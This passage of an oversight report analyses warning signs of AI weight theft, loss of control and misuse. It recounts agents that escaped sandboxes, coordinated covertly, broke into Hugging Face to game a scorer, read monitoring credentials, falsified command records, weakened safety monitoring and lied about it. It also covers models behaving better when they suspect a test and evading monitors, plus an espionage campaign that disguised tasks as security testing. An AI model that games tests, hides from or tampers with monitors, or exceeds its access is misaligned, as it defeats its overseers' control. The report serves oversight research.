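| Intelligence that someone intends to steal weights | Government agencies | Months or more | Seldom gives a date or a method |
| Failed security test | The developer's testers or outside auditors | Weeks or months, if no thief knows of the flaw | Reveals a weakness, not an attack |
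| Unusual access or behaviour by an insider | Colleagues, or staff who review access logs | Days to months | Usually has an innocent explanation |
| Compromised password or other credential | Security staff | Minutes to weeks | Common, so easy to dismiss |
| Abnormal outgoing traffic | Automatic monitoring | Minutes without a traffic limit, possibly days with one | Copying has already begun |

The earliest signs are the least specific. The September advisory shows that governments can sometimes name organisations seeking a model's capabilities, and IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that the agencies also alleged potential government knowledge of the operations. Such a warning justifies lowering the traffic limit, reviewing who has access and putting more people on call, but it doesn't give a developer reason to cut a particular connection.

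A recent case at OpenAI shows what signs of an insider threat can look like. On 30 September 2026, the company found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the device to an engineer, said he had planted it a few days earlier, and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him the following week. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices, but no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights. Other signs became public only after the arrest. A court filing showed that he had a one-way ticket out of the country (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*), and prosecutors revealed contacts with a Saudi royal (The Hacker News, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device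 Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge*).

The charge concerns intercepted conversations, and no court has yet ruled on his guilt. If the allegations are true, the company caught him early, but it did so by finding a physical object. A plane ticket or a foreign acquaintance is no evidence of theft on its own, and a developer that treated either as a sign of theft would accuse many innocent employees. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data; in the other 60% or so, colleagues apparently had nothing to report.

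Access records are better grounds for raising an alarm than impressions of someone's character. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited period. Under such a system, unexplained requests and access without a request both stand out.

A developer may have very little time to respond to a stolen password. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass the access to others who do the serious damage. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's security firm Mandiant, found that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. For a developer, that means replacing the password at once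 and investigating afterwards, which would delay an innocent employee by perhaps an hour.

Security tests are the only signs on the list that an overseer can produce whenever it likes. RAND's recommendations for resisting capable states include having testers who work for the developer regularly try to steal the weights. If they succeed and nobody notices, the overseer learns of the weakness before a thief exploits it. Developers can also plant decoys, such as a fake weights file that no employee has reason to open. Anthropic uses decoys, although RAND reports that many experts believe they don't work.

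### How long intruders stay unnoticed

A window of 9.3 days is useful only if somebody notices the thief within it. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get inside companies by being hired. Intrusions that used one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that espionage groups often hide in devices such as routers, which typically lack the monitoring software that companies run on their computers.

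A thief sending data steadily at 10 megabits per second could move about 13 terabytes in 122 days. Keeping the total below 100 gigabytes over that period would require a limit of about 76 kilobits per second, or roughly 1,600 words of text per second.

These figures may be too pessimistic for weight theft. They measure time from the break-in, when the thief may still be far from reaching the weights, and moving a terabyte of data is easier to notice than reading someone's email. A frontier developer may also monitor its weights more closely than an average company monitors any of its systems. On the other hand, Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody eventually discovered.

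The victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. Attackers often announce themselves to demand a ransom, but a thief who wants to use a model in secret has no reason to. If we exclude the cases where attackers announced themselves, outsiders alerted the victim about 40% of the time. A developer's own alarms are therefore not enough, and the overseer needs a channel through which cloud companies, other developers and intelligence agencies can report what they see.

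Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so in at least half of the espionage cases the record of the break-in could have been gone before anyone looked for it. An investigator would then be unable to tell whether someone had missed a warning sign.

### Which thieves an alarm can stop

RAND grades security from level 1 to level 5 by the attackers it can probably defeat. Level 1 is for amateurs, level 2 for opportunistic professionals, level 3 for criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 for routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 for those states' top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4.

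Alarms are most useful against attackers in the middle of that scale. A criminal group that steals a password and starts a large transfer leaves several signs, and a traffic limit with an automatic cut-off can stop the transfer before the copy is complete. A state can wait for months, recruit an employee or take the hardware, and may leave no sign the developer can see. Anthropic's 2025 protections explicitly excluded attackers of this kind, along with insiders who can access the systems that process the weights. Against these attackers, an overseer has to rely mostly on barriers that work without an alarm, such as a hardware limit, and on keeping few copies of the weights and letting few people reach them.

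One of the joint laboratory's own member governments might also want a private copy of the weights. If every alarm goes to the whole council, that government learns that someone has noticed and can speed up the theft or hide the evidence. The laboratory's security staff should have the authority to cut a connection before telling the council why.

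## Warning signs of loss of control

When operators lose control of an AI system, it is already inside the developer's network, whereas a thief who wants the model's weights has to break in first. The system usually has permission to use the computers it goes on to misuse, so the first misuse can look like ordinary work or a technical fault.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also published a detailed timeline that readers can use to work out who saw each warning and how much time was left.

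### From a note to a break-in

Some of the agents were in training, where a model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces whatever earns a high score. Others were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Most were supposed to work alone, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with little or no internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages.

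OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes what went wrong. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the shared service asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the unauthorized internet access.

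On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Heavy agent activity continued and brought the service down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with the known vulnerability fixed, which also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

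By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The break-in began early on 11 July, and two days later agents were copying the company's private source code.

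Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's systems, and on 20 July its staff linked that activity to Hugging Face.

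The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and METR concluded that they had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. An overseer watching for an AI system with hostile aims could easily have dismissed this behavior as cheating on a test.

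### How much time each sign left

In the table, the point of no return is 04:38 on 11 July, when an agent first received confidential data from a Hugging Face server. All times are in UTC. Each lead time is counted from when the sign appeared. Anyone with the power to stop the runs would have learned of the sign later, so the real lead times would have been shorter.

| Sign | Date and time | Lead time | What came of it |
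|---|---|---|---|
| First note from one agent to others | 12 May, 17:06 | 59 days | No known response |
| Forbidden internet access | 26 May, 18:24 | 45 days | An internal team saw some of it, but the July responders' leaders did not grasp what was happening |
| Monitoring alert | 27 June | 13 to 14 days | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| Outage | Late on 4 July | About 6 days | Staff repaired it as a security fault |
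| Internet access regained | 8 July, 00:06 | 3 days | No known response |
| Agents share exposed Hugging Face passwords | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 hours | No known response |
| Hugging Face's public notice | 16 July | 5 days too late | OpenAI did not recognise its own agents |
| OpenAI's alert | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days too late | OpenAI began stopping the runs |

The first note was a polite request for a missing file, and few people would have reported it even if they had read it. An automated monitor might have caught what followed. OpenAI already used such monitors to read models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations in this incident. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that had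 no monitoring by default.

In late May, staff saw agents cooperating against the rules. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response, five weeks later, did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. They therefore treated the problem as a software vulnerability.

The alert of 27 June is the most instructive of the missed signs, because the responders diagnosed it correctly and had about two weeks to act. A likely reason the run was allowed to continue is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so hacking looked like expected behavior. Staff can avoid this mistake by listing the systems agents may access before a test begins. The on-call engineer then only has to check whether the agents have accessed any other system, which is much easier than judging whether they look dangerous.

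The service rebuilt after the outage came online early on 6 July, and agents were using it to reach the internet less than two days later. After a break-in by a human, a security team closes the hole and also removes the intruder. Here the team closed the hole, but the company then started new evaluation runs that gave similar agents the same impossible tasks and access to the same kind of service.

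Together, the signs were strong evidence that a break-in was coming, though no single sign before July proved it. Suppose the chance of a serious escape in a given season is 1%, and each of three signs (the late May sighting, the June alert and the July outage) is five times as likely if an escape is under way as if it isn't. If the signs are independent, the first raises the chance to about 5%, the second to 20% and the third to 56%. These numbers are invented, and the signs were not independent, since all three involved the same service. Even so, someone who knew of all three would have had far more reason to stop the runs than any of three people who each knew of only one.

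Hugging Face's notice was a fire alarm in the original sense, a complaint from a victim. It came after the harm and did not identify the attacker, because the company did not know who was responsible when it reported the attack to the police. OpenAI made the connection only because its own alert led investigators to a set of stolen passwords that Hugging Face recognised.

### Fast enough for one harm and too slow for another

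On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. At that speed, they could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in after any of the earlier warning signs, including the one that came only 19 hours before it. They did not because no one decided to stop the runs in June or early July.

The same response was too slow to protect OpenAI itself. According to OpenAI, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in its cloud systems within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert. The secrets included credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent with such credentials might one day be able to disable the tool's alerts.

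By the time OpenAI reacted, the attack on Hugging Face had already died down. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July. It could not determine why, but no alarm was involved. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still in use. A developer without a complete list of its running models can't be sure that it has stopped them all.

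OpenAI has since connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a paging system, which is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, which would have been ample time. But OpenAI made this estimate when it already knew what the agents had done, and the next incident may look different.

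The July 2026 loss of control was temporary, because OpenAI's staff could still stop the agents once they tried. It was a near miss for a permanent loss of control, in which a system keeps running somewhere its operators can't reach. Nobody yet knows how much warning there would be before that happened.

### Signs in the training records

Some of the earliest evidence was in OpenAI's own training records, but nobody looked there until after the attack, when the company searched millions of records of what its models had thought and done. In one of the training runs that produced the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly probed parts of their computer environment unrelated to their tasks. When probing helped them finish a task, they earned a reward, which taught the model to probe more.

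The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly constant during the run, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. A monthly total would not have shown this rise, so a developer has to grade incidents by severity and plot each grade separately.

Another warning was available before the evaluation started. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. A developer can check a test for tasks that no model has solved, and either remove them or watch them more closely. This check takes almost no effort and doesn't require detecting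 an agent's misconduct as it happens.

### Other agents, found late or by luck

The July break-in followed a long series of smaller incidents. A May 2026 METR report on the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some agents had escaped from sandboxes and some had tried to cover their tracks. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company.

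Developers often learned of such cases by chance, as OpenAI did with the Medicare entry. Anthropic learned that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed one of its researchers.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident. It had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test on a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's later changes, which include tighter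 limits on internet access and real-time monitoring.

Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most were from May or June, so the public learned of them about four or five months after they happened. A few days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the agents might have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

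Anthropic reported on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. It called the impact minimal. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and, according to Fortune, called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

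The false tip did little damage, but it shows that oversight is weak when it relies on victims to report harm. The police received the tip at once but could not tell that an AI system had sent it. Anthropic's records could be used to trace the tip, but only if someone read them.

### When a model suspects a test

An overseer that can't read every record has to rely partly on tests. A model's good behavior in a hundred staged situations offers some reassurance, but only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't detect a test.

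On 2 December 2026, AISI published evidence that models often suspect they are being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure does not measure deception. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026) cites in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. The audit examined the model's internal workings as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier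 models. But cheema complains that Anthropic did not say which way the choices changed or by how much.

The other study, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls these results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task.

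A short calculation shows what this does to a quiet test. Let p be the chance, before the test, that a model would misbehave seriously in real use, and let c be the chance that the test catches such a model. Assume that a safe model never sets off the alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous (p) and a test has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous model (c). If the test finds no misbehaviour, the chance of danger falls to about 2%. But suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 96% of the time and, when it does, misbehaves only a fifth as often, roughly the drop that peralice measured. The test's chance of catching it then falls to about 19%, and a result with no misbehaviour lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to about 8%. The overseer learns almost nothing from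 this result, even though the test and its result look the same as in the first case.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated. Developers may be tempted to excuse the misbehaviour because of that belief. The researchers rebuilt the July test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

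### Monitors that see less

Monitoring models in real use avoids part of this problem, because an overseer can see how they behave outside tests. But monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AISI paper behind the December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

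One such property is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A model that can plan for longer without writing leaves less for a monitor to read. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's new paging system depends on that reasoning being readable. The paper recommends that developers regularly publish a few indicators of this kind so that outsiders can follow the trend.

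AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. It tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, which refused to try in 64% of runs. When the model did try in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

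Agents may also falsify the records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated from the July incident, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR saw were small, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different records. An overseer can guard against falsification with a separate system that the agents can't reach and that keeps its own log of network traffic and commands.

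Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer's incidents, while their ability to detect loss of control fell behind. AISI's results support her claim about detection. Containment still has an advantage over detection, because a sandbox with no route to the internet protects outsiders even if nobody notices what the agent is doing.

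### Can there be a fire alarm for AI?

People who study AI risk have disagreed for years about whether the world will get a usable warning. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher in the field, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would settle the matter in time. He cited a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who sat alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expected nothing to do this for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He thought each sign would be ambiguous and people would keep waiting for fear of looking foolish.

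Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* in 2021. She doubted that fear of embarrassment explains as much as he thought, and pointed out that people often act on shared dangers without anything like a fire alarm. Lesser events can also partly serve as alarms, and groups can find other ways to stop their members from waiting for each other to act.

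The June alert resembles the smoke-filled room. Competent people saw the alert, traced its source and took no further action, though nobody has shown that embarrassment was the reason. The public reaction in July also gives Yudkowsky some support. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. But OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring within weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. None of this settles whether the world will ever agree that general AI is near, which was Yudkowsky's main subject. Grace's view is more useful to an overseer with a narrower task. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does what Yudkowsky thought only a fire alarm could do, because an engineer who pauses a run under it is following instructions and doesn't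 need courage.

Researchers who expect AI to improve gradually are more hopeful. They argue that weak systems will fail in small ways before strong systems can fail catastrophically, and that developers will learn from the small failures. The events of 2026 confirm the first claim. Dozens of minor escapes came before the attack on Hugging Face, and that attack did limited damage.

An internal team at OpenAI saw the agents' behaviour in May, and on-call staff let the run continue in June. In July, the company closed the hole it had found but did not address the behaviour that led the agents to keep finding new ones. Meanwhile, training was reinforcing that behaviour. OpenAI notes that the agents that built the July message board came from a model that had trained while the earlier message board and the forbidden internet access were available. The small failures were therefore both a sign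 and a cause of the larger one. A developer that leaves such failures uncorrected during training may be teaching the model to repeat them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was more pessimistic in a personal essay in August 2026. She thought this warning might be the last clear one, because the agents had made little effort to hide from people and later ones could hide better. She expected that within about six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to find them. She also worried that companies might cover up what they found.

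Warnings have continued since then, including the two monitoring cases in October, though none has been as dramatic. Her six-month forecast runs until about the end of February 2027, so it is still open. The December findings on unwritten reasoning and undetected escapes fit the mechanism she describes. But OpenAI now monitors far more of its research than it did in July, and the agents' reasoning about weakening its monitors was still readable. Even without knowing who is right, it makes sense for an overseer to treat every clear sign as if it were the last if there is a substantial chance that later ones will be fainter.

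### Which indicators to watch

The events of 2026 suggest five warning signs. The lead times come almost entirely from the Hugging Face incident, so they are examples rather than averages.

| Indicator | Lead time so far | What should count as a warning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking in training | Probably weeks, but found only afterwards | A rise in serious cases, even if the total is flat | Depends largely on readable reasoning |
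| Unauthorised communication between agents | 59 days, then 2.5 days after the rebuild | Any message between agents meant to work alone | The first messages look harmless |
| Unauthorised access | 45 days, then 3 days after the rebuild | Any success, or repeated attempts | Hacking tests set off many innocent alerts |
| Unexplained outages | About 6 days | Any outage that staff trace to agents | Engineers tend to repair the fault and move on |
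| Tampering with monitoring or logs | None measured | Any attempt | A successful attempt hides itself |

The agents moved much faster the second time. They took 59 days to get from the first note in May to the break-in, but only two and a half days from the first message on the rebuilt board. The later agents had learned in training that such tricks could work, and many of them ran on a more capable model. An overseer that bases its response time on a warning sign's first appearance will probably be too slow for the second.

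Tampering deserves the fastest response, even though nobody has measured how long before harm it tends to appear. Like the other signs, it indicates that an agent may cause harm, but it also makes an overseer less likely to see any further signs, so a failed attempt may be the only warning.

In the hypothetical theft, the joint laboratory's council took twelve days from the first sign to act effectively. With that delay, it could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in by responding to the first note, the forbidden internet access or, barely, the June alert. It would have been about six days too late if it had started responding at the outage, and nine days too late if it had started when the agents regained internet access. The council can therefore act in time on slow indicators, such as the rate of serious rule-breaking in each training run. For fast indicators, someone on site must be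 able to stop the run before the council meets.

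## Warning signs of catastrophic misuse

Nearly all the early evidence of the Hugging Face break-in was on OpenAI's own computers. Misuse is harder to track because an attacker needs a model for only part of the work. A developer may see someone ask for help with a dangerous virus but can't see whether that person then rents a laboratory.

### From a capability to an attack

The path to mass harm starts when a model becomes able to give serious help with an attack. Someone then seeks that help, prepares, and acts.

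| Step | Who can see it | What they might see | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability appears | The developer's testers | A high score on a test | Add safeguards or delay release |
| Someone seeks it | The developer, if the model runs on its computers | A suspicious pattern of requests | Close the account and tell the police |
| That person prepares | Suppliers, banks, police, security firms | An odd order, or probing of a network | Refuse the order, investigate, warn the target |
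| That person acts | Victims, hospitals, network defenders | Illness, or systems that stop working | Limit the damage |

A biological attack becomes irreversible when the attacker releases the pathogen. Police can seize the material before then. After the release, the first victims may feel well for days. Disease surveillance is still worth having because doctors who recognise an outbreak early can save many lives, but it can't prevent the attack.

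When a cyberattack becomes irreversible depends on what the attacker wants. Spying becomes irreversible when the stolen data leaves the network. Sabotage may become irreversible when it shuts down a system that people's lives depend on, because patients can die before a hospital restores its files from a backup. Defenders who notice an intruder before then can still remove them from the network.

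### Setting an alert level

Tests can give a warning before anyone has thought of an attack. In a dangerous-capability test, the developer gives a model tasks that would be useful to an attacker, such as finding flaws in software or answering questions about laboratory work, and scores the results. Google DeepMind (2024) built the first version of its safety framework on such tests. It defined "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a role in severe harm, and promised to test often enough to be warned before a model reached them.

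To get advance warning, a developer sets an alert level below the danger level. Suppose the danger level is 20 points above the alert level and scores rise by 5 points a month. The developer then has four months of warning. But if a model passes the alert level the day after a test, nobody finds out until the next test, so the developer can lose up to the full time between tests.

| Time between tests | Time left if scores rise 5 points a month | Time left if they rise 10 points a month |
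|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1 month too late |
| 6 months | 2 months too late | 4 months too late |

These are worst cases. On average, the developer loses half an interval, but an overseer concerned with irreversible harm should plan for the loss of a full one.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest safe gap between the two levels. If scores rise by r points a month, tests are T months apart, and the developer needs R months to confirm a result and put safeguards in place, the gap must be at least r × (T + R) points. If scores rise by 5 points a month, with quarterly tests and two months to respond, the gap must be at least 25 points, so the gap of 20 is too small. If scores rise twice as fast, the gap must double, so a developer that keeps the same alert level while its models improve faster gets less warning each year.

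Progress may also come in jumps, because a new model can be much better than the last. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy dealt with this by requiring tests each time the computing power used in training had grown fourfold, whatever the date (Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*). Whether that is often enough depends on how quickly computing power turns into ability. If each doubling adds 8 points, a fourfold increase adds 16, so a test will fall within the 20-point gap between the two levels. If each doubling adds 12 points, a fourfold increase adds 24, and a model can pass both levels between tests.

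### How the margin disappears

A score measures what testers got a model to do, and an attacker may get it to do more. Drawing out a model's full ability, called elicitation, can involve better instructions, extra tools or more time to reason. If a skilled user could score 15 points more than the testers did, only 5 points of the 20-point gap remain, and the four-month window is really one month. Kasirzadeh points out that red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, depends heavily on their expertise and creativity, and that passing such a test doesn't rule out every kind of misuse. She also notes that tools added after release can make a model more capable, and that models that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination. A model may also underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

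A test can also become too easy. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, its score can hardly rise even if its abilities do, so progress appears to have slowed. Developers therefore need a harder test ready well before the old one stops distinguishing between models, and they have to run both for a while to find out what score on the new test corresponds to the old alert level.

The last difficulty is that other developers' models catch up. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the strongest closed models by some months. Once weights are published or stolen, the developer can't recall them or monitor their use. When a closed model passes the danger level, its developer can restrict access, but everyone else should assume that a similar ability will be freely available some months later.

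A capability test is also a warning to people outside the developer, who can use the time it gives them to repair software or improve disease surveillance. An open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in August 2026 was one such warning. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks and wrote of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Some signatories sell security products and so gain from the alarm, but they were also among the few who had seen the test results.

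### What developers do now

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published policies for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. In 2026, the largest developers made different changes to how they use capability levels.

In April, Google DeepMind added a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" to some areas of its *Frontier Safety Framework* to identify less extreme risks sooner. One of them concerns stealth and situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes the change but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability. An outside overseer may therefore not learn of a risk even if the company detects it earlier.

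Anthropic has moved away from fixed capability levels. Its original policy tied each level to a set of safeguards and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. When Anthropic replaced that policy in February, it said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits. The company had hoped that predefined thresholds would give the whole industry a clear point at which to act, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity", according to the news report *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires Anthropic to write risk reports and provides for external review of them.

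Unclear test results are a problem for any alarm that depends on a threshold. Better evidence would help, but it takes time to collect. If a developer spends three months carefully studying whether a model really helps novices, and scores rise by 5 points a month, the next model may score 15 points higher by the time the study ends. It is safer to treat an unclear result as an alert and take modest precautions while the study runs.

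OpenAI's Astra is the clearest recent case of a capability threshold affecting a model's release. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company still planned to release Astra broadly, but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Restricting access gives defenders a head start until someone steals the model or a competitor offers the same ability to everyone.

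### Watching accounts

Once a model is in use, its developer can look for people trying to misuse it. Automatic filters called classifiers check requests for signs of danger, and staff investigate the accounts that stand out. The developer can then ban a user, warn a target or go to the police.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an espionage operation by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. During a ten-day investigation, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected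 organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities.

Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work in the attack. The operators had told it they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they had divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. A classifier that judges one request at a time would have had little basis for flagging them. Anthropic says that sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Speed was another clue, since the accounts made thousands of requests, at times several a second, which no person could do by hand. Operators can disguise a request's purpose more easily than such a fast pace, although they could slow down if they knew the pace would give them away.

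The ten days were far fewer than the 92 that passed in the Medicare case, but the attack moved faster. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a way into a target and two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. The human operators spent at most half an hour approving these steps. Even if moving around inside the network took another day, a target could have lost its data long before the ten days ended. Banning each account immediately was therefore much more useful than waiting to learn the full extent of the attack.

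Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much harm the alarm prevented. The company doesn't say when the campaign began or when the successful break-ins took place. Most of the targets escaped, but their own defences may have protected them. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Later models may make fewer of these mistakes.

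A ban also doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access on to other teams, so the victims needed to know about the intrusion before they could cut off that access. A developer sees only what people do with its own model. An attacker who expects a ban can spread the work over several developers' models, or finish it on an open-weight one.

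The 2025 campaign was not an isolated event. A public index of security reports lists 37 separately labelled groups under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. The number may reflect better detection as well as more misuse.

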